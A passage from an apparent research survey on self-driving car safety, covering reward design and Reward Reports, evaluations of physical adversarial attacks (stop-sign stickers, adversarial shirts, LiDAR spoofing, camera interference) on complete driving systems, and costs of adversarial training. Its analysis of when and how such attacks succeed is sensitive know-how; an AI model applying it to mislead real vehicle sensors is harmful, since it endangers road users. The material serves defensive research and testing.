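With a penalty of 10, the car scores higher by not waiting when the risk of a crash is below about 18%. A penalty of 1,900 lowers that threshold to 1%. No finite penalty lowers it to zero, and a very large one can make the car score higher by not driving at all. At 100,000, a drive with a crash risk of 1 in 1,000 earns slightly less than staying parked. The formula also deducts the same amount for hitting a child as for hitting a bollard, and deducts nothing for frightening someone or blocking an ambulance.

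A developer can test many penalties and see how the car drives with each, but the results won't show how much delay is worth accepting to reduce the risk to a stranger. Koopman and Widen's approach would remove some of these trade-offs from the reward, for instance by requiring the car to wait whenever someone is on a crossing.

Once a car meets the pass mark, its developer can stop working on the failures that remain. Suppose a car passes if it crashes in no more than 1% of 10,000 test scenes, and 100 of those scenes include a wheelchair user. If it crashes in 50 of these and in 40 of the other 9,900, its overall rate is 0.9%, so it passes despite crashing in half the scenes with a wheelchair user. Lowering the limit to 0.5% wouldn't necessarily make wheelchair users safer, because the developer could meet it by eliminating the other 40 crashes.

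This criticism applies to anyone who takes a good score under a simple reward like CAT's as proof that a car is safe for everyone around it. It would be unfair to direct it at CAT itself, which presents a training method and uses the reward to test it.

### Keeping a record of the choices

Reward Reports are the most concrete remedy that the critics offer. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, designed them as documents that developers write before releasing a system and keep updating afterwards. Each has six sections:

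1. System details: who runs the system, when, and how to contact them.
2. Optimization intent: what the system is meant to achieve, what the reward measures and how it might go wrong.
3. Institutional interface: who has a stake in the system, and whether they can contest its decisions.
4. Implementation: how the developers built the reward, how they measure its parts and where the data comes from.
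5. Evaluation: how they tested the system, and which safety standards it has to meet.
6. Maintenance: when they will revisit the report, what would make them do so sooner, and a log of every change.

The second section separates performance metrics, which shape the reward, from oversight metrics, which developers monitor but don't train on. For a car trained with CAT's reward, progress and collisions would be performance metrics. Crash rates for each kind of road user could be oversight metrics, and would reveal the failure that the 0.9% average hid. The sixth section could name a group, such as a disability organisation, with the power to demand an audit.

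New users of MovieLens, a film recommendation website, once had to rate 15 films before they got any recommendations, and 12.6% of them never finished. A completed example report for the site records this as a reason for replacing the rule. Without such a record, the people a rule shuts out can easily disappear from the data.

The same example shows a weakness. It lists film producers' interests as out of scope and has "N/A" under required standards of performance and safety. Both answers are reasonable for a small film website, but the developer of a car would fill in the same form and could also decide that some group's interests were out of scope. The examples show what a Reward Report looks like, but they don't show whether writing one makes a system safer.

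The form can also be used for systems that don't use reinforcement learning. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) suggests treating such systems as if they were learning from rewards whenever they take in data from their surroundings to pursue a designer's goal. A hardened detector that a company keeps retraining on new attacks would probably qualify.

Gilbert (2022), in *Sociotechnical Specification for the Broader Impacts of Autonomous Vehicles*, would widen the specification to include the effects large fleets could have on traffic, house prices and emissions, which developers usually treat as outside their responsibility. He sorts these problems by how much agreement already exists about them. Technical problems only need solving, sociotechnical ones need further justification before anyone puts a fleet in control of them, and social ones have no agreed definition. For example,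 a fleet's direct effect on air quality is fairly straightforward to measure, while the effects of mining cobalt for its batteries raise political questions about supply chains.

A company that takes responsibility for traffic flow or access to shops also gains influence over them. Gilbert says companies shouldn't dictate public policy, and suggests that fleets may have to become public utilities or answer to public officials, but he doesn't say how companies and governments would coordinate.

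### The engineers' reply

Supporters of explicit tests can answer that every car reflects these choices, whether or not anyone writes them down. A written reward or pass mark at least lets other people see the choice, repeat the test and argue for a different number. The wheelchair example supports their point, because anyone with the test results can calculate the 50% failure rate.

Cooper and Levy (2022), in *Fast or Accurate?*, describe a real engineering case in which a car's sensors don't all detect a pedestrian at the same moment, and reconciling their data takes time. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. Engineers have to decide how accurate the car's picture must be before it acts, and Cooper and Levy see this seemingly technical detail as a choice between public values. They want tools that let regulators examine that choice, both when setting standards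 and after a crash. They agree with the critics about what is at stake, but their remedy is a more precise specification.

Vague rules can also favour powerful companies. Andrus and colleagues cite the European Union's data protection law, which left some requirements so loosely defined that large companies could establish their own standards before the law caught up. Koopman and Widen likewise warn that companies have an incentive to interpret a safety definition in whatever way makes compliance cheapest, and conclude that a standard should state exactly what it means.

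Even effects that are hard to define can be measured roughly. Gilbert (2021), in *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, considers cars passing through an open-air market and proposes simulating how many shops the average pedestrian visits. If ten shoppers visit 60 shops without the cars and 45 with them, the average falls from 6 to 4.5. This doesn't capture everything people value about a market, but Gilbert argues that a simplistic measure is better than ignoring the effect.

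Engineers have also begun to include the critics' demands in their own methods. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) requires that engineers derive a specification of a car's behaviour explicitly from the needs of the people concerned, and that they be able to adapt it when those needs change. Someone who objects to a rule should be able to find out which need it was supposed to meet.

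Discussion also has to end at some point, because a car needs settled rules to drive by, and delay also leads to deaths. Cooper and Levy put road deaths in the United States at about 35,000 a year. If a fleet of self-driving cars could prevent 1% of them, each year of further debate would mean about 350 preventable deaths.

Dobbe and colleagues accept much of this. They describe a dilemma between including enough people to make a decision legitimate and reaching requirements that someone can build. Their rule is to settle in advance any question that would keep the system from working and leave the rest to the people affected. This rule is of limited help with safety, because a car can work well enough to complete its trips while the question of who bears the risk remains open.

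The engineers' reply is therefore strongest when the test is public and people outside the company can get it changed. CAT's reward is published, so researchers can rerun its experiments with a different penalty. Commercial developers often reveal much less. According to the white paper by Gilbert and colleagues, Tesla didn't document how its decision to rely on cameras alone affected such things as the distance its cars kept from the vehicle ahead, so neither owners nor other road users could judge whether the decision had made them safer.

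## Do laboratory attacks work on complete vehicles?

For most of the perception attacks described so far, researchers tested individual networks and counted the frames or scenes each one got wrong. But a car approaching a stop sign photographs it dozens of times and only has to recognise it early enough to brake.

At 30 mph, a car travels 13.4 metres per second, so a camera that takes 20 frames per second records one every 67 centimetres. If the car brakes hard, at 6 m/s², it needs 13.4² / (2 × 6), or about 15 metres, to stop. If its detector can first recognise a stop sign from 40 metres away, the car has 25 metres, or about 37 frames, to detect the sign before it must brake. An attack that hides the sign only during the last 15 metres has no effect, because the car is already braking.

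Tracking software typically starts following an object after several detections in a row and drops it only after several misses in a row. Apollo's settings are four detections and six misses. If an attack hides a sign in 60% of frames at random, the chance that the detector misses it in all of six given consecutive frames is 0.6⁶, or just under 5%. A tracker that waits for 40 misses in a row would almost never drop the sign.

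The later stages can also make an error worse. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 papers and traced how sensor errors spread. Tracking can turn a false vehicle that flickers in and out into a continuous one, and prediction can extend its path so that a collision seems imminent. So an attacker who can't make a false vehicle appear right in front of the car may still cause hard braking with one further away.

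### Stop signs in a simulated driving system

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether three earlier attacks could make a complete driving system run a stop sign. One was the version of Eykholt and colleagues' sticker attack that targets detectors. The researchers printed the altered signs at full size, filmed them from 45 metres away down to 4 metres, and measured how often four detectors missed them at each distance. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, and deleted its detections of the sign at those rates. The car had a tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot.

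In ten runs at each speed, the car never crossed the stop line, even though the most successful attack had hidden the sign 71.2% of the time on average. That average is misleading because it gives equal weight to nine distance ranges, and in five of them the detector couldn't find an ordinary stop sign either. By the same calculation, a stop sign with nothing on it would count as hidden 66.4% of the time.

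The attacks also tended to fail at the distances where the car needs to detect the sign in time to brake. At 15 to 20 metres, just before a car travelling at 30 mph has to brake, one detector still found an attacked sign in 90.4% of frames.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks to work between the distance at which the car first detects a sign and the distance at which it must brake. They also accounted for how small a sign looks for most of the approach. The table shows how often the simulated car ran the sign, leaving out speeds at which it didn't reliably stop for ordinary signs.

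| Attack and detector | Speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| Newer attack, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| Newer attack, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| Newer attack, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| Newer attack, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| Newer attack, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

So the original attacks failed largely because their designers chose the wrong target. A faster car is easier to fool because it has to start braking farther from the sign, where the sign looks small and these attacks work best.

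Gentle braking also allows earlier attacks to succeed. At 35 mph, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 20 metres to stop, but one that brakes at 3.4 m/s² needs 36. With the gentler limit, even the original attack on YOLOv5 made the car run the stop sign in 20% of trials with Apollo's tracking settings and 50% with Autoware's. The result that earlier attacks never worked therefore depends on the car braking hard.

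That finding also doesn't extend to pedestrians. The simulated car hit a pedestrian wearing an unmodified adversarial T-shirt from earlier research in 47% of runs on average, and a redesigned shirt raised this to 82%. The comparison lacks a figure for ordinary clothes, so some of those collisions may have had nothing to do with the pattern. All the redesigned attacks assume a white-box attacker, and nobody drove a real car at the signs.

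### Commercial cars that remember signs

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested real cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, out of a list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, but they don't say which result belongs to which car.

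The researchers couldn't inspect the cars' networks, so they designed stickers to fool two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They used three attack methods, for a total of 30 combinations of attack, car and sign. They drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver. The tests didn't measure whether a car would brake.

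Of the 30 combinations, two hid the sign every time, both from the same car's stop-sign function, and the other 28 never hid it. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar networks.

Part of the explanation may be that many cars keep detected signs in memory. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds and cleared it only after passing its location. Ordinary tracking usually drops an object within about three seconds.

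With this kind of memory, a hiding attack has to succeed in every frame where the car could otherwise recognise the sign. Suppose stickers hide a sign in 80% of frames, frames are independent, and one detection is enough for the car to remember the sign. The chance that the car misses the sign in all 20 frames of an approach is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%.

But successive frames, taken 67 centimetres apart, are nearly identical. They share the same light, the same dirt on the lens and the same sticker pattern, so stickers that fool the network in one frame will probably fool it in the next. Suppose the light is right for the attack on 60% of approaches, where the stickers work in every frame, and that they work in only half the frames on the other 40%. The stickers still hide the sign in 80% of frames overall, but the car misses it completely on about 60% of approaches, instead of the 1.2% expected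 if frames were independent. Wang, Luo and colleagues deleted detections at random, frame by frame, so their simulation may have understated how often the attacks would succeed.

The result also depends on how much evidence the car needs before it stores a sign in memory. If it needs four detections in a row, as Apollo's tracker does, independent misses at the same 80% rate would keep it from storing the sign on about 98% of approaches.

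Wang, Xie and colleagues turn the idea into a formula. They divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to recognise and remember a sign:

chance of hiding a sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m, where m = d / (v·t)

Here f is the attack's success rate in each stretch, d is the distance from which the car can normally detect the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time it needs to memorise a sign. By this formula, the sticker attack's average success rate against a network the attacker could inspect falls from 56.8% to 6.6% for a whole approach. The second attack's rate falls from 87.1% to 45.1%, and the third's from 47.5% to 5.2%.

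Memory can't explain all of the failed attacks, though. The only car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the only car that the attacks fooled had memory. The stickers may have transferred badly to most of the cars' networks.

The formula also suggests that attacks would succeed more often in ordinary driving than in the tests. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres. If it needs one second to memorise a sign and the attack succeeds 80% of the time in each second, the sign stays hidden on 0.7% of approaches. At 30 mph, the car covers the same distance in 3.7 seconds, and the sign stays hidden on about 44% of approaches.

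### False signs and false lane lines

Memory has the opposite effect when an attacker wants the car to see a sign that isn't there, because one success is enough:

chance of showing a false sign = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − f_m)

If a poster has a 20% chance of fooling the car in each frame, independently of the other frames, it has a 98.8% chance of fooling the car at least once in 20 frames. For one published method, Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that attacks designed on one network and tried on others would hide a real stop sign on 12.4% of approaches but create a false one on 64.2%. They didn't test false signs on their four cars, but they list an earlier study that tested them on a Tesla. A car that acts on a false stop sign could brake in moving traffic.

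Lane markings may also be more vulnerable than signs. A car can store the location of a stop sign, which doesn't move, but it has to keep measuring the lane to steer, and a typical lane leaves only about a metre to spare on each side. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites work in which patches on the road surface made automated lane-centring systems leave the lane within a driver's reaction time. A supervising driver might therefore be unable to correct the steering in time.

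Nguyen and colleagues also projected false lane lines in front of small research cars, which swerved far from their normal course. The cars travelled at 1 to 2 metres per second and had a single camera and no defences, so the result is weak evidence about full-size cars.

### Interference with newer LiDARs

An attacker can interfere with a LiDAR without making a physical object, by firing laser light at the sensor. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested this on nine LiDARs, because almost all earlier research had used a single older model, the VLP-16. Of the nine, only the VLP-16 let them insert a shape of their choice, such as a false car. Many newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses, so an attacker can't predict when to fire. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) also describes such sensors as an effective defence against false points.

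Hiding real objects is easier because it doesn't require precise timing. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues found a method that still worked on newer sensors and could erase enough points to hide five cars. It worked much less well on LiDARs that mark their pulses with a "fingerprint" to recognise their own echoes.

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) largely overcame that defence too. They also attacked the LiDAR on a car travelling at 60 km/h, starting from 110 metres away. They hid an object from the sensor at least 96% of the time until the car reached its braking distance of 20 metres. This answers the objection that an attack has to keep working over the whole approach.

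In another test, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues let Autoware drive a vehicle, and it crashed into a mock car that the attack had hidden. This is the most direct evidence that a sensor attack can cause a real self-driving system to crash. But they ran that test at 5 km/h, at night on a private road, with an older type of LiDAR. None of their tests combined the high speed, the newer sensor and a crash.

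### End-to-end networks in closed loop

In modular cars, tracking and sign memory are separate programs, so results for those cars may not apply to end-to-end networks. In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked two end-to-end networks, Transfuser and Interfuser, while the networks drove a 1,130-metre route in the CARLA simulator. They simulated three kinds of attack on the cameras: blur caused by sound waves that disturb the image stabiliser, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, and faint pixel changes that create ghost objects. The attacker couldn't query the networks or see their weights.

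The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100. With every frame blurred, it had 11 collisions, got stuck after 65% of the route and scored 0.13. Blurring one frame in 11, or about two per second, still led to two collisions with vehicles and a score of 36. Transfuser also received unaltered LiDAR readings, but these didn't prevent the collisions.

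The results are too erratic to show how dangerous the attacks usually are. Interfuser scored only 74 without an attack, because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, but scored 100 in three of its 18 attacked runs. Transfuser got a perfect score under some severe interference but scored 13 under mild interference. The researchers appear to have run each setting once, on a single route, and small changes early in a simulated drive can alter all the traffic that follows.

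*Off the Rails* (2026) reports a less extreme result for a patch that an attacker could place in the scene. With the patch, DiffusionDrive, another end-to-end planner, came dangerously close to a collision in 22.8% of cases, up from 4.9%. The test used recorded driving logs, so it doesn't show how many of those cases would have become crashes.

### Choosing what to train against

A developer who trains a detector on the original stop-sign attacks would spend much of the effort on distances at which the detector can't detect even an ordinary sign. The redesigned attacks are better training material because they concentrate on the frames in which a detection can still change what the car does. Those frames should include some taken from far enough away for the car to brake gently.

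Frame averages are also a poor training target. Two detectors that both miss a sign in 80% of frames can differ greatly in how often they miss it throughout a car's approach, so the attacks used in training should keep the same pattern on an object as the car gets closer. For cars that remember signs, false signs deserve at least as much attention as hidden ones, though most attacks tested on complete systems try to hide something.

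Training is less promising against LiDAR interference, because a detector can't recover points that the sensor never recorded. The detector might learn to treat a suspiciously empty area as a warning, but changing the sensor addresses the cause. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a chip that varies its pulses unpredictably and is meant to measure distance only from its own echoes.

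Researchers staged all of these attacks themselves, so the success rates show what an attacker could do, but not how often anyone tries it on a public road. A developer needs to know both to decide how much clean accuracy to give up for protection.

Measuring the first number requires tests on complete cars at normal speeds, with attacks designed for the whole system. Testers should run the same car against these attacks with an ordinary network and with a hardened one. They should also drive it past unaltered signs and objects, because cars sometimes fail to stop even without an attack. Testers should then report the share of approaches that end in a violation or a crash.

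Showing that an attack rarely works would also take many more runs. An attack that works 63% of the time will still fail three times in a row in about 1 of 20 sets of three runs, so three failures on a car park roof only rule out success rates above about 63%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a success rate above 5% with the same confidence takes 59 failures in a row. Wang, Xie and colleagues needed more than two hours per car to drive past 14 signs three times each. At that pace, 59 drives past each sign would take about 40 hours per car, and the light would change during that time.

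*MetAdv* (2025) connects the CARLA simulator to physical vehicles, which lets researchers test a real car in dangerous simulated traffic without endangering anyone. The altered signs and objects would still have to be real, because an attack's success depends on how the car's camera captures the printed pattern at each distance.

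## Does hardening improve driving outside the training scenarios?

A self-driving car spends almost all of its time in traffic where nobody has altered a sign or is trying to hit it. If hardening makes the car drive even slightly worse in that traffic, hardening may cause more crashes than it prevents. The car will also face dangers its developers never thought of, and learning to resist stickers on signs or cut-ins may not prepare it for those.

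In ordinary traffic, the effect seems to depend on what the training changes. Training on altered sensor data often makes a network less accurate on normal data. The loss was about a third of the clean score for Zhang and Wang's detector, 3% for RobustTraj's forecasts and close to zero for training against Tu and colleagues' rooftop objects. Training against dangerous simulated drivers more often improves a planner, and policies trained with CAT and AlignADV both crashed less in normal scenes. This is probably because sharp cut-ins also happen in real traffic, where leaving room for them is good driving. Pixel noise designed to fool a network doesn't occur on ordinary roads, and a network that learns to resist it may lose some accuracy on normal images.

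### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Suppose a pedestrian detector can use a person's outline and 101 faint texture cues as evidence. The outline gives the right answer 95% of the time, and faint pixel changes can't alter it. Each texture cue is right only 65% of the time, but if the cues' errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right about 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training will therefore teach the detector to rely on the cues.

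An attacker who can slightly change every pixel can flip all 101 texture cues at once. Adversarial training therefore teaches the detector to ignore the textures and use the outline. The detector is then right 95% of the time with or without an attack, so its error rate on clean images rises from 0.1% to 5%. A bigger network wouldn't help, because no detector can rely on textures that an attacker can flip.

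In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) examined how such a loss affects a moving robot. They built a wheeled robot that follows a person and starts and stops in response to hand gestures. One network recognised the gestures in camera images, and another turned LiDAR readings into movements.

Hardening the gesture network against pixel changes too small to notice (1 or 2 steps out of 255) reduced its accuracy on unaltered images from 98.4% to 92.8% with the weaker hardening and to 71.9% with the stronger. In seven test scenarios, the ordinary network and the weakly hardened one each made two mistakes that started or stopped the robot, while the strongly hardened one made 18. The small loss of accuracy therefore had no visible effect on the robot, although seven scenarios are too few to rule one out.

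For the LiDAR network, they replaced the usual small changes with whole sets of dangerous situations, in a method they call safety-domain training:

min over θ of [ average L(θ, x, y) + λ · average of max over x′ in D of L(θ, x′, z) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on recorded examples. D is a set of readings in which something is right in front of the robot, x′ is the reading in D that the network handles worst, and z is a safe response, meaning anything except driving forward. λ controls how much the second term counts. The training computes an upper limit on the worst loss, so it can guarantee that the network never drives the robot forward for any reading in D.

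| When the robot must not drive forward | Clean accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Three neighbouring beams read under 20 cm, others up to 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| One beam reads under 20 cm, others up to 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| One beam reads under 20 cm, others up to 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

Altered LiDAR readings could make the network without a rule drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. It still completed all seven scenarios, none of which included an attack. The networks with a guarantee against this flaw couldn't get around a few boxes or down a narrow hallway.

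The networks with the two milder rules failed only while driving forward, close to the situations their rule covered. This fits a theorem in the paper. If training pushes the error in the protected situations below a limit that the network can't reach across all its data, the average error outside those situations will be at least as high as inside them. The guarantee can therefore move errors into situations the rule doesn't cover.

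### Do bigger networks solve the problem?

The network with the strictest rule got only 57.3% of its own training examples right, so it may have been too small. A year later, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) tested whether larger networks and newer training methods would change the result.

They had a theoretical reason to expect an improvement. A network with about n adjustable weights can fit n training examples. Fitting them smoothly, so that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output, takes at least n × d weights, where d is the number of values in each example. Their driving networks take colour images of 160 by 48 pixels, so d is 160 × 48 × 3 = 23,040. A smooth fit to 10,000 such images would take at least 230 million weights, but their largest driving network had 7.7 million.

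The researchers trained 456 networks on three tasks. In the driving task, networks learned to steer from camera images that a human driver had recorded in summer and winter. Hardening ranged from none to 8 steps per pixel. The networks then drove in a closed-loop simulator, 100 times in each of four conditions. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road.

Most of the networks without hardening completed all 200 summer and winter runs. The largest network and a vision transformer, a newer design that reads an image as a sequence of patches, tolerated heavy hardening better than the basic network. At the highest levels of hardening, none of the networks could drive safely.

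The other two conditions, autumn and night, didn't appear in the training data. Hardening made every design drive worse in these conditions, especially in autumn, although a network that ignores faint textures might be expected to cope better when the leaves and the light change. Ordinary training produced the best driving in all four conditions.

The results on the gesture task were more hopeful. Lechner and colleagues hardened their largest network, a vision transformer with 304 million weights, by disturbing both the weights and the images during training. Hardening raised its accuracy on new clean images from 85.9% to 88.9%, and its accuracy under attack from 20.8% to 89.7%. However, a smaller network with ordinary training still had the best clean accuracy, at 94.1%.

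That supports the idea that network size accounts for part of the trade-off, and driving networks have grown since 2022. But the driving test covered only staying on the road, with no other traffic, so it doesn't show how a large modern network would behave after hardening.

### When caution causes injuries

A car that avoids more obstacles isn't safer if it also stops for shadows, because the vehicle behind may hit it. Suppose a car and the van behind it are both travelling at 30 mph, and the van's driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². To avoid a collision, the van needs a gap of about 7 metres if the car brakes at 3 m/s² and about 20 metres if it brakes at 6 m/s².

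Even a low false alarm rate can cause many needless stops, because a car passes far more harmless objects than real obstacles. Suppose a fleet passes 10 million harmless objects and 1,000 real obstacles a day, and hardening reduces the number of missed obstacles from 10 to 5 but raises the false alarm rate from 1 to 10 per million harmless objects. The fleet then misses 5 fewer obstacles a day and makes 90 more needless stops. This is an improvement only if a missed obstacle does more harm than 18 needless stops, which will vary with speed and traffic.

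Hardening can cause the kind of error that leads to such stops. For example, Chen and colleagues' hardened OpenPilot network badly underestimated the distance to far-off cars in noisy images.

Hard braking has recently injured test drivers. TechCrunch obtained records from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, on people who supervise Waymo and Zoox cars during testing. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains. Zoox test drivers said that their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026, at almost any speed, after wrongly detecting something on the road.

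According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, one driver in Phoenix missed more than 150 days of work after a Waymo car braked for no known reason. In at least two other cases, a Waymo car braked hard without a clear cause. But some hard stops are justified, such as one described by SlashGear in which a Waymo car braked for children in its path and the test driver then needed 175 days off work. Zoox says hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few for the millions of miles its cars have driven.

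The raw injury counts don't show whether the software is getting worse, because injuries rose as companies drove more test miles (Gizmodo, *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers*). The records cover only employees, but *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (Hively, 2026) says that some passengers have experienced sudden stops too. People outside the car can also get hurt. US regulators opened an investigation into Zoox after motorcycles ran into the back of two of its cars that had braked suddenly (The Washington Times, 2024).

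These reports mention false detections and complete shutdowns of the driving system, and they leave some of the stops unexplained. None identifies adversarial training as a cause, but the injuries are still a good reason to count needless hard stops whenever researchers test a hardened car. The CAT experiments measured how much of its route the car completed. That would reveal a car that hardly moves, but not one that brakes hard for a plastic bag and then continues.

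### Testing a policy on its own training generator

Researchers often test a hardened policy with the same program that generated its training scenes. The result can be misleading even if they hold some scenes back for the test.

Suppose a scenario generator produces adversarial cars that cut in from the left nine times out of ten. A policy trained on these scenes can learn to move right whenever a car appears on its left, without learning to brake for a cut-in. Its crash rate might fall from 30% to 5% on held-out scenes from the same generator, because most cut-ins there also come from the left. But a cyclist on the car's right would be in more danger than before the training.

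This could easily happen, since CAT tends to pick the same opponent path repeatedly. The CAT and AlignADV experiments also included recorded traffic that their generators hadn't altered, which makes their results more trustworthy. However, recorded traffic mostly tests ordinary driving and contains few of the unusual situations that hardening might prepare a car for.

A benchmark can have the same flaw without any opponent. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) point out that the usual tests in the CARLA simulator reuse scenarios from the training data, so a network can score well by remembering what to do. Their benchmark, *Fail2Drive*, has 100 pairs of short routes. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA scenario, and the other has the same road and traffic with one unfamiliar change, such as an animal crossing in place of a pedestrian.

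The table shows how often seven learned driving models completed the routes successfully. The last row gives the result for a rule-based expert that receives exact information from the simulator. The researchers extended this expert to handle the new scenarios, so its score shows that nearly all the routes are solvable.

| Driver | Familiar routes | Unfamiliar routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
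| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

The average fall for the seven models was 22.8%. This is a relative figure, as *Fail2Drive* says and as *BLUE* (2026), a paper on driving models that use language, confirms by writing out the formula:

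change = 100 × (unfamiliar − familiar) / familiar

The average success rate fell by 15 percentage points, from 63% to 48%. Relative drops can make weak drivers look better than they are. Orion had the smallest relative drop, but it completed fewer unfamiliar routes than PlanT 2.0, which had the largest.

### What the models had learned instead of driving

PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, so perception errors can't explain its failures. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones from a construction site but left the large warning sign blocking the lane, the car hit the sign and its combined score fell from 100 to 0. PlanT 2.0 had apparently learned to change lanes in response to the cones, not the obstacle in its way. When they put a mailbox on the centre line, where it blocked nobody, the car swerved to avoid it, probably because the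 mailbox was about where a cone would be.

The researchers also blocked a road with a wall, usually one showing a full-size picture of a road. The four strongest models fell from nearly perfect scores to zero. They included TransFuser++, whose LiDAR should detect a wall regardless of the picture on it. An extra sensor helps little if the planner hasn't learned that solid objects block the road.

The four models struggled most in situations that called for unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. Their combined scores fell by an average of 53.6% there, compared with 7.2% where they only had to slow or stop for something that looked unfamiliar. Stickers and snow on stop signs affected one model, SimLingo. Its stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios, but only because it stopped too far from the line. The stickers weren't designed to fool a network, so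 the result is weak evidence about deliberate attacks, but it suggests that sign recognition wasn't these models' main weakness.

The paper doesn't describe any of the seven models as adversarially trained, so Fail2Drive can't yet show whether hardening helps with unfamiliar hazards. Researchers could find out by training two copies of one model, one with adversarial scenes and one without, and running both on the paired routes. The usual training might not help much, because practice with pixel noise or sharp cut-ins doesn't teach a car to stop and wait when the whole road is blocked. The results also come from CARLA alone, and Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that the results apply to real roads.

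### CriticalScenes and its hundred near-crashes

Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, provide a better test of whether training on dangerous scenes carries over to new ones, because they used different software to create the training scenes and the test scenes. Their program makes a training scene as follows:

1. Rebuild a recorded nuScenes street as an editable 3D model, with the vehicles as separate objects that can be moved.
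2. Pick a point that the self-driving car will reach 5 to 15 seconds later.
3. Plan a drivable path that brings another vehicle to that point at the same moment, or leave a vehicle standing in the way.
4. Plan an escape, either by swerving or by braking, and discard the scene if none exists.
5. Render what the car's cameras would see, and repair flaws in the images.
6. Reject scenes with impossible geometry or badly distorted vehicles.

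This method produced 188 usable scenes from 53 recorded streets, each taking about 20 minutes of processing on average. Theocharous and colleagues used 100 of them for training, along with 100 ordinary scenes. The other vehicle aims for the path in the original recording, so the danger doesn't adapt to the planner's weaknesses. In the CAT experiments, fixed opponents of this kind helped less than adaptive ones.

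They retrained the planning parts of UniAD and SparseDrive, another end-to-end network, and left the perception parts unchanged. SparseDrive chooses among 18 template paths, and they added nine more based on the generated escapes. They then tested both networks on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark that puts a vehicle on a collision course in photorealistic versions of nuScenes streets. The table shows collision rates over 2,000 runs per network.

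| Network | Head-on | Stationary vehicle | From the side | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, original | 90.2% | 33.1% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| UniAD, retrained | 94.0% | 23.1% | 78.4% | 65.2% |
| SparseDrive, original | 69.0% | 56.3% | 32.8% | 52.7% |
| SparseDrive, new templates only | 74.0% | 61.0% | 36.0% | 57.0% |
| SparseDrive, retrained | 50.6% | 19.7% | 14.4% | 28.2% |

SparseDrive's collision rate fell by nearly half. The new templates alone slightly raised the rate, so the improvement came from training on the scenes. The test scenes are fairly independent of the training scenes, though both sets come from nuScenes and so share its cities and cameras.

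UniAD hardly improved, and it crashed more often in head-on and side encounters. Yet in open-loop tests on 20 critical scenes held back from training, the distance between its three-second plan and the reference escape had fallen from 16.77 metres to 1.99. Theocharous and colleagues suggest that SparseDrive benefited more because it had ready-made templates for emergency manoeuvres, but they didn't test this explanation.

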